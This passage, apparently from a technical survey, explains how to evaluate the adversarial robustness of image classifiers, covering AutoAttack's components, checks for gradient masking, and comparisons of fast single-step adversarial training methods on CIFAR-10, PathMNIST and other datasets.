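Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying all three by 100 gives the same result. On individual networks, robust accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

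Another option is the MIFPE loss, which divides all the scores by the gap between the two largest before applying cross-entropy. This keeps the gradient usable for the attack even when the network is very confident.

Changing the loss does not always make an attack stronger. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 40-step PGD left accuracy at 93.2% with the cross-entropy loss and 94.0% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, so the tester should keep the results from every loss.

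### Counting each input under its worst attack

An attacker needs only one successful attack on an image, and it need not be the same attack for every image. Suppose that three attacks give these results on five images, all of which the network classifies correctly without an attack:

| Image | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with DLR | Gradient-free attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
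| 2 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The average accuracy over the three attacks is 67%, and the strongest single attack gives 60%. But the network withstands all three on only one image, so its robust accuracy under this set of attacks is 20%. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a(x) is the image that attack a produces from x, the right calculation is

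$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x))$$

The tester takes the worst result across all attacks for each image, then averages over images. Averaging each attack's results first and then choosing the worst attack gives the same or higher accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image count, though they note that in practice its difference from the strongest single attack's result is often very small. In Croce and Hein's results, the difference ranges from zero to a few percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network had 59.54% accuracy under the strongest attack and 59.53% under the combination of attacks, but for another network the figures were 29.10% and 26.93%.

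### Inside AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies this count to four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and keeps part of its previous movement as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks whether to halve the step size at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving it returns to the best image found so far, so it searches widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising area.

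Croce and Hein compared APGD with six PGD variants on the same 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best fixed PGD setting. With the DLR loss, the averages were 48.53% and 50.47%, respectively. Changing the loss therefore mattered more than tuning the step size on these networks.

The first version of APGD in AutoAttack maximises cross-entropy. The second uses a targeted form of DLR and runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Targeting takes more computation but can find errors that an untargeted attack misses. On one CIFAR-10 defence, untargeted APGD with DLR and five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while the targeted version reduced it to 35.93%.

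FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it, again for nine target classes. FAB uses gradients of the scores but no training loss, and it can work on some networks with masked gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, uses only the network's scores, and may query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

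Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show why the combination helps. The first two rows below cover the networks of Mądry et al. and Wong et al. The other four cover defences published by Atzmon et al. (2019), Pang et al. (2020), Chan et al. (2020) and Xiao et al. (2020). All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
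| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wong | 83.34 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the two adversarially trained networks, the gradient attacks give nearly the same results and Square Attack is weaker. APGD with cross-entropy barely affects Atzmon's defence, the one with vanishing gradients. FAB finds no errors in Xiao's defence, where Square Attack does best. Targeted DLR was the most reliable component across the study. The robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 points above that of the best attack, while the largest gaps for the other three were between 59 and 89 points.

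AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks. For the remaining network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation, which had used a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

### What AutoAttack can miss

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It can fail when a defence changes what counts as a mistake. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that pairs each real class with a dummy class. Training steers adversarial images of a cat, for example, into the "dummy cat" class, which the network then reports as "cat".

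AutoAttack tries to raise any other score above the score for "cat". The easiest one to raise is often "dummy cat", which leaves the final answer correct. A successful attack must raise the score of some other real class above both "cat" and "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues built an attack that works against both labels at once and adjusts their weights as it runs. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. Another comparison in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42%, with the new attack run for 1,000 iterations. The exact figures depend on the set-up, but the new attack roughly halves the measured robustness in both comparisons.

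The attack also needs changes when a defence is randomised, because the gradient differs each time the network runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step of APGD. They left out FAB because its images end up so close to a decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification. One defence's accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random values first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, and the tester should correct it before restoring the randomness.

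Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. If the operation changes the image only slightly, the attack can apply it when computing the network's output but skip it when computing the gradient.

Even a well-chosen attack can be weak if the software implements it badly. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), APGD is optimal or nearly so in its original code and in the AdvLib library, but far weaker in the ART library. The paper says such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Before relying on an implementation, the tester can run it on a public network with a known result.

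Shortened versions of AutoAttack also need a clear label. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and ran the other attacks with less computation. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. That difference could change the order of two closely matched training methods, though it is small compared with a catastrophic collapse.

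### Newer attacks from 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack can be slow on large networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing the two highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 graphics processor. The paper's alternative lets the attack temporarily exceed the perturbation budget, which may help it escape a local peak in the loss.

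At a budget of 8/255, the attack begins with a step size of 4/255 and allows changes of up to 12/255 for the first ten steps. It then returns to the 8/255 limit, except for one step that pulls the image back to within 4/255 of the original. After 30 steps, it halves the step size and repeats the pattern, exceeding the budget by less. Before checking for an error, it clips a copy of the image to the original budget, so any successful example stays within the threat model.

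Pan, Wu and colleagues tested their attack on 105 networks from RobustBench, and it reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of them. It also needed on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes, which compute the network's output, and 15.9 times fewer backward passes, which compute gradients. The results are strong for networks with informative gradients, but the attack has no gradient-free component, so it cannot replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking.

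Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, combine two losses in a single run. Their simpler version uses cross-entropy to initialise APGD and then switches to DLR. The improved version, A+, adds a few steps that push the image away from an unlikely wrong class before the main DLR phase. These are their results for one CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy:

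| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |
| A+ and targeted DLR together | 67.25% | 2,080 s |

A+ comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Using the losses in the opposite order works less well, leaving 69.55% accuracy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted DLR in AutoAttack with their method, but the standard version already uses targeted DLR, and adding A+ to that lowers accuracy by only 0.04 points here. A+ is therefore mainly useful as a faster check during development, when a researcher may need to test a network many times.

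Researchers still disagree about how much a fixed set of attacks can show. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al., 2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, to avoid overestimating robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) objects that current ensembles don't indicate how far their results are from the true worst case. It also argues that rankings at a single budget can be unstable, because one network may be more robust at small budgets and another at larger ones.

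### Signs that an attack is failing

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a faulty attack, but they stress that no checklist is sufficient because an ineffective defence could pass every item.

If robust accuracy falls as steps are added and then levels off, the attack has probably converged for its current settings. If PGD never does better than a one-step attack, the implementation probably contains an error or uses a poor step size. Plotting the loss at each step for a single image can help find the problem. If the loss does not mostly move in the intended direction, a smaller step size may help. If the loss does not change at all, the gradient may have vanished, and the tester can then try a different loss function.

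**A gradient-free attack beats the gradient attack.** An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that one without them can, so this result is strong evidence of gradient masking. Croce and Hein found it on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 90.57% accuracy under both versions of APGD and 88.56% under Square Attack. The tester should find the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds, look for something they have in common, and then repair the gradient attack, for example by changing its loss or replacing an operation that blocks the gradient. Random search is a cruder version of this check. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If any of these changes cause errors that PGD missed, the PGD attack needs improving.

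**A transferred attack beats the gradient attack.** A transferred attack computes its changes to the input on another network, so masking in the tested network does not affect that computation. If it succeeds where the direct attack fails, that again suggests masking, and the same repairs are needed. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence, because the source network may have been a poor choice. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, with seven-step PGD examples from two other networks. Accuracy fell to 86.0% on examples from an ordinary network and 64.2% on examples from a separately trained copy of the robust network, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise using a source network as similar as possible to the tested one, and also trying a strong adversarially trained network or several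 networks at once.

**A working attack with an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero.** With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If accuracy stays above zero, the robust accuracy measured at smaller budgets is not credible either. The tester should then run the same code on an undefended network and on a network that other attacks have already broken. If the attack fails on either, the code or its settings are at fault. If it works on both, the tester can remove parts of the defence one at a time to find the one that stops the attack.

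Measuring accuracy at several budgets gives a further check. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a sound attack should never rise with the budget. This check can expose catastrophic overfitting even without PGD, because a network with this problem may be less accurate under a short FGSM step than under a full one.

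## Comparing training methods under the same strong attacks

Plain FGSM training can end with zero accuracy under PGD, so in practice single-step training needs a remedy for this collapse. More than a dozen remedies exist, and each requires more computation or memory, or lowers clean accuracy. PGD training is the alternative for anyone with enough computing power. To compare these options, a tester has to run the same strong attacks on every network and record its clean accuracy and the computation and memory used to train it.

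### Random starts and early stopping

The simplest remedy is the random start. For each training image, Wong and colleagues draw a random perturbation within the budget, take one gradient step from there and clip the result:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big)$$

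Training then updates the weights on x + δ. If the budget is 8 pixel levels and the step α is 10, a pixel's perturbation that starts at −6 and moves up ends at 4. One that starts at 3 would reach 13, so clipping reduces it to 8. The network therefore trains on images with some perturbations at the limit and others inside it.

With a step of 10/255, this FGSM training method had 46.06% accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds. Wong and colleagues concluded that it was as effective as PGD training. The 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training supports this, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues ran seven-step PGD training with their own faster methods, it reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

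Their other remedy, early stopping, keeps the network from before the collapse instead of preventing the collapse. After each epoch, they run five-step PGD on a single batch of training images and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. With early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 0.00% for the full run, but its clean accuracy was 71.14% instead of 85.18%. Much of that drop in clean accuracy is probably because the stopped network missed the last part of the schedule, in which the learning rate falls towards zero.

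### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy from 2020, GradAlign, tries to keep the loss close to linear, so that a single gradient step remains a good attack. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

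The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For an image of two pixels, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2. If the second gradient is (1, −2) instead, the cosine is 0 and the penalty rises to 1. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so its penalty is 0.

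The penalty takes a lot of compute because it contains a gradient, which training has to differentiate again to update the weights. According to de Jorge and colleagues, GradAlign therefore needs about three times as much compute as plain FGSM training.

### N-FGSM

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, also begins with random noise but treats it as a change to the training image instead of as part of the attack. The noise can therefore exceed the perturbation budget, and there is no clipping afterwards:

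$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon), \qquad x_{\text{train}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y))$$

Clipping can cancel the gradient step when the noise is large. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the noise changes a pixel by +12, and the gradient step adds another 8. Clipping reduces the total from +20 to +8, the same result as clipping the noise alone, so the step has no effect. Without clipping, the full step is kept, and a training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε at each pixel, although the test attack must still stay within ε.

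De Jorge and colleagues tested N-FGSM with PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at budgets up to 16/255. It never collapsed, and it matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy with a third of the computation. They also report that random-start FGSM fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Wong and colleagues had reported 46.06% robust accuracy. At that budget, random-start FGSM seems to be close to collapse even when it works, so small differences between training runs can decide whether it collapses.

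The original scores for these methods are now mainly of historical interest. The training runs were short, usually 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and longer runs give the collapse more time to occur. Later training recipes have also raised the accuracy of several methods, so an old score for one method is hard to compare with a new score for another.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to remove such differences. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in a single codebase and trained each one in the same way:

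- The network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the closely related PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.
- Training lasts 100 epochs, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation for every method, and no additional or synthetic images.
- Each method has three runs, with seeds 0, 1 and 2.
- Training uses label smoothing and weight averaging, with the same settings as in Pan's weight-drift experiment.
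- The final network is the checkpoint, or saved version, with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on images held out from training.

Besides PGD and AutoAttack, they test each network with CR Attack, the attack by Pan, Wu and colleagues that temporarily exceeds the budget. They also record training time and peak memory. These are mean results for eight of the methods on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent:

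| Training method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT (plain FGSM) | 69.17 | 42.99 | 42.49 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 77.66 | 49.15 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.64 | 53.07 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 53.57 | 52.87 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 55.33 | 54.63 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 56.69 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
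| PGD-AT (no weight averaging) | 85.35 | 48.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD-AT-WA (with weight averaging) | 82.36 | 55.05 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs around each image, and LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training. Both come within about half a point of PGD-AT-WA under AutoAttack and take roughly 40% as long to train. GradAlign is hard to justify on these figures because it is only 0.22 points above N-FGSM and takes almost three times as long.

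The fastest method to train in the benchmark is FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of random-start training designed to converge more smoothly. It trained in 1,824 seconds, about a quarter of PGD-AT-WA's time, and reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.85 points below PGD-AT-WA.

The savings in training time depend on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds to train, longer than PGD-AT-WA's 28,573, and was less robust. Memory can also be a constraint. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training, needed 18.57 GB on the same dataset, compared with 4.61 GB for LIET and 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. The extra memory made little difference to robustness, as FGSM-PGI and LIET differed by only 0.33 points under AutoAttack.

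Good results on one dataset do not guarantee good results on another, as the mean AutoAttack accuracies show:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| PGD-AT-WA | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

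NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it did worse than plain FGSM training. LIET stayed close to PGD-AT-WA on all three datasets.

Pan and Yao are also among the inventors of LIET and three other methods in the benchmark, and they wrote the code for all the competing methods. The code and configurations are public, so others can check whether each competing method was implemented fairly. Until someone does, a lead of a few tenths of a point for LIET deserves some caution.

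### How the attack changes the ranking

On CIFAR-10, LIET has the highest accuracy under PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-50. Under AutoAttack, the highest is PGD-AT-WA, which is only seventh under PGD-10. FGSM-UAP, which starts its training attack from a perturbation that works on many images, drops from second under PGD-10 to seventh under AutoAttack.

These reversals occur because the networks lose different amounts of accuracy when the attack gets stronger. Between PGD-50 and AutoAttack, PGD-AT-WA lost 3.7 points. Apart from plain PGD training, the nineteen other methods each lost at least 4.4 points, and LIET lost 6.0. A comparison that stopped at PGD-50 would therefore have favoured single-step training on this dataset. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-100, where PGD-AT-WA lost 5.0 points and four single-step methods lost less, although all four started from lower accuracy.

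More PGD steps would not have corrected the ranking. LIET's accuracy fell by only 0.72 points between 10 and 50 steps, so PGD had nearly converged. But PGD can overestimate robustness even when it has nearly converged. SSAT, another single-step method, had an accuracy of 52.40% under PGD-10 and 51.46% under PGD-50, but 38.33% under AutoAttack. It appears about three points more robust than random-start FGSM under PGD-50, but nearly five points less robust under AutoAttack. The change of loss function and the other attacks in AutoAttack caused errors that longer PGD runs did not.

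LIET and PGD-AT-WA differ by 1.64 points under PGD-10 and 0.50 points under AutoAttack. Whether such small differences are meaningful depends on how much results vary between runs.

### Which checkpoint to test

Plain FGSM training gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10 in the experiments of Wong and colleagues, yet FGSM-AT has 42.49% under PGD-50 in the benchmark. The main reason is probably the choice of checkpoint. If θₜ is the network at checkpoint t and V is the set of held-out images, Pan and Yao test

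$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{t^*}, \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t\ \text{Accuracy}_{\text{PGD-10}}(\theta_t; V)$$

For CIFAR-10, V has 1,000 images. If a network collapses halfway through training, the table shows its accuracy from before the collapse, so the rule works like early stopping. The results also look similar. Wong and colleagues obtained 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% robust accuracy with early stopping. In the benchmark, FGSM-AT has a clean accuracy of 69.17%, the lowest of any method on CIFAR-10, as one would expect from a network saved early in training.

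Weight averaging probably helps too, because averaged weights can remain robust for a while after the current weights collapse. The benchmark does not separate the effect of weight averaging from that of checkpoint selection.

A benchmark score therefore measures a training method together with its rule for selecting a checkpoint. It gives the robustness of the best checkpoint from training, which is what matters to someone who saves checkpoints and can run PGD on them. It does not show whether the method stays robust to the end of training. Someone who trains with FGSM-AT for a fixed number of epochs and keeps the last network could expect 37% accuracy under AutoAttack and get 0%. Reporting scores for both the best and the last checkpoint would cover both cases.

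Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images to select a checkpoint takes about 10,000 gradient computations. An epoch of FGSM training on the remaining 49,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 98,000, so checking after every epoch adds roughly a tenth to the computation. Selection also means that the training procedure as a whole is no longer purely single-step, because it uses PGD to choose which weights to keep, though it never trains them on PGD examples.

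The attack used to select the checkpoint should also differ from the one used for the final score. If a network's gradients at some point in training keep PGD-10 from finding adversarial examples that exist, its PGD-10 accuracy will overstate its robustness, and that checkpoint may be selected. AutoAttack can then reveal the weakness but can't recover a better checkpoint that was rejected. Running a fast attack with a different loss on the held-out images would reduce this risk.

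### The comparison with PGD training

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The strength of that conclusion depends on which version of PGD training they are compared with. Plain PGD-AT has 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and fifteen of the nineteen faster methods exceed it, one by only 0.01 points. None exceeds PGD-AT-WA, which has 50.49% accuracy.

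The PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA rows differ by 6.16 points under AutoAttack and by about 1% in training time. The single-step methods all use weight averaging, so comparing them with plain PGD-AT mixes the effect of the training attack with the effect of averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging and label smoothing to every method, but the plain PGD-AT row must be an exception for averaging, so it may be one for label smoothing too. Compared with PGD-AT-WA, which is the fairer baseline, LIET scored 0.50 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.26 lower on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 higher on Tiny-ImageNet, and took between a third and two-fifths of the training time.

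The best single-step methods still deliver nearly all the robustness of PGD training under this recipe, but they don't clearly surpass it. A complete comparison would also include LIET and N-FGSM without averaging, to show whether single-step training depends on averaging more or less than PGD training does.

### SORA and harder datasets

Most single-step training methods were developed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they now perform similarly. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested them on other images and found much larger differences. Their method, also called SORA, adjusts the length of the training step according to the curvature of the loss.

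Let g be the gradient at the random starting point, p its sign and g′ the gradient after a step in direction p. The slope of the loss along p is the sum of g's absolute values, written ‖g‖₁, at the start of the step and pᵀg′ at the end. SORA uses their ratio:

$$r = \frac{p^{T} g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\right) \ \text{if } r < 1, \quad \text{otherwise } \alpha_{\max}$$

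If the loss is linear, its slope does not change, so r is 1 and the step can take its maximum length. If the slope has fallen, the loss is approaching a peak and a long step may go past it. The earlier one-variable loss, 1 + 3d − 4d², shows where the formula comes from. Its slope is 3 at d = 0 and 1 after a step of 0.25, so r is 1/3. Dividing the step by 1 − r gives 0.25/(2/3) = 0.375, which is where the loss peaks.

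SORA replaces the step taken in this calculation with a constant, α₀ = 0.02 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the new step is 0.04, or about 10/255. The step can be at most 2ε, or 16/255 at the usual budget. SORA keeps a moving average of r and applies the resulting step to the next batch, drawing each pixel's step at random between zero and α*. Training already computes both gradients, one for the attack and one while updating the weights, so the method needs no extra passes through the network.

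The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, gives an early warning. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. A trainer could use it to decide when to stop or change the attack, without running PGD.

Teymourian and colleagues report accuracy under FGSM as well as under the stronger attacks, so their results show the full gap. Those below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a PreActResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of human tissue. All are means of three seeds, in per cent:

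| Dataset | Trained with | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85.21 | 85.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 78.91 | 53.52 | 48.76 | 43.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | SORA | 79.68 | 54.02 | 48.96 | 43.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 2 steps | 83.78 | 53.48 | 46.70 | 42.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 79.17 | 54.62 | 50.99 | 46.46 |
| PathMNIST | FGSM | 36.54 | 80.81 | 1.94 | 0.42 |
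| PathMNIST | N-FGSM | 74.86 | 55.39 | 18.84 | 1.90 |
| PathMNIST | SORA | 84.88 | 55.59 | 43.56 | 35.54 |
| PathMNIST | PGD, 2 steps | 83.49 | 55.27 | 47.50 | 40.84 |
| PathMNIST | PGD, 10 steps | 77.62 | 57.63 | 54.47 | 50.70 |

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and SORA are equally robust. On PathMNIST, they still have almost the same accuracy under FGSM, but under AutoAttack, accuracy is 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for SORA. N-FGSM has 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10, so testing with PGD-10 instead of FGSM could still overestimate its robustness by about 17 points.

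SORA chose the maximum step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, which may be why it does no better than N-FGSM there. On PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step, and removing the adaptive step length cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel instead lowered accuracy only to 45.35%. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to a lack of variety in step size, but this experiment gives more support to choosing the right length than to varying it at random.

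With a WideResNet-28 on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM but lower AutoAttack accuracy (14.31% against 16.58%). Its developers' claim that it matches or surpasses the best fast methods in every setting is therefore slightly overstated. They used the same settings for SORA throughout, which makes its results on new datasets more convincing, although they had run limited tuning experiments on PathMNIST.

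Two-step PGD training also outperformed SORA on PathMNIST, by 5.3 points under AutoAttack. It needs three forward and three backward passes per batch, compared with two of each for SORA and eleven of each for ten-step PGD. On a dataset where single-step training is fragile, one extra gradient step may be a better use of computation than a more elaborate single-step method.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of the FastAT Benchmark. N-FGSM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 43.96% accuracy under AutoAttack here and 47.77% in the benchmark. This 3.8-point difference comes from the training recipe and testing procedure, and is larger than the gaps between many of the methods. SORA's 43.97% therefore does not show that SORA is less robust than LIET.

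### Fine-tuning a robust network

Single-step training is more stable when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started from two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned these models (continued training them on a new task) with either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD. They tried four fine-tuning methods, from updating every weight to updating only the final layer (linear probing).

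On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, training the Swin network with FGSM at a budget of 4/255 gave PGD-10 accuracy 0.35 points lower on average than training with PGD, and took 24.6% of the time. Across five datasets, the average loss was 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255. For the ViT network at 8/255, it was 1.85. FGSM also gave slightly higher clean accuracy on average.

AutoAttack gave similar results on the two datasets where Zhao and Bagchi ran it. At 8/255, PGD and FGSM fine-tuning averaged 26.4% and 25.9% on dog pictures, and 41.5% and 41.1% on flower pictures. Each figure is based on 1,000 test images, so the differences are too small to show much about which method is better, but the figures rule out a collapse.

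GradAlign and random-start FGSM, both remedies for collapse, brought no benefit on Caltech256 at 8/255. Under PGD-10, plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68%, and random-start FGSM averaged 53.28%. GradAlign also took 51% longer than plain FGSM.

When Zhao and Bagchi updated all the weights on Caltech256, however, the FGSM network began to overfit at 12/255, and at 16/255 it was 10 points less robust than the PGD network. With linear probing, training did not collapse even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that leaving most weights unchanged prevents the network from reaching the degenerate minimum.

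The headline figures may be better than a user would get in practice, for two reasons. Zhao and Bagchi report the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test set over the 40 epochs, so they selected the epoch using the test images. The time saving also covers only the fine-tuning, because someone else had already done the robust ImageNet training.

It is also unclear how much of the stability comes from robust starting weights and how much from the transformer architecture. Zhao and Bagchi trained a network from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, and it ended with almost no accuracy under PGD, but it was a ResNet-50 because training a transformer from scratch would have taken too much compute. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.91% after FGSM training and 22.21% after two-step PGD training, so it did not collapse. On PathMNIST,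 the same architecture trained with FGSM had 82.40% accuracy under FGSM but 8.02% under AutoAttack. The architecture may therefore help on some datasets, but it does not prevent the collapse by itself. Fine-tuning the same transformer from robust and ordinary weights would show how much the robust weights contribute.

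## How many networks to train and how to report their spread

On CIFAR-10, LIET and PGD training with weight averaging differ by half a point under AutoAttack, and retraining both from new seeds might reverse their order. To judge how likely that is, a tester needs several networks per method and a measure of how much their scores vary. Single-step training complicates this because a network occasionally collapses and loses nearly all its robustness, while the others often vary by only a few tenths of a point.

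### Seeds, attacks and test images

Changing the training seed changes a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Many single-step methods also draw different random noise for each run. An attack with random starts may find different adversarial examples each time it runs on the same network. The test images are only a sample of all the images the network could be given. These three sources of variation need separate treatment, because repeating one part of the experiment does not measure the variation from the others.

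Changing the random seed of a thorough attack has very little effect on the measured accuracy of ordinary robust networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks from their leaderboard. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was between 0.000 and 0.018 percentage points, or less than two of the 10,000 test images. Results may vary more for randomised defences and those with zero gradients, which the leaderboard excludes, and for PGD with a single start.

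The software made a larger difference. Croce and colleagues found that changing the versions of two standard libraries shifted the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network by up to 0.16 points, or eight images out of 5,000, so they now fix the versions.

The uncertainty from the test set follows from its size. If a network's true robust accuracy under an attack is p and the test set has N images drawn at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

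$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

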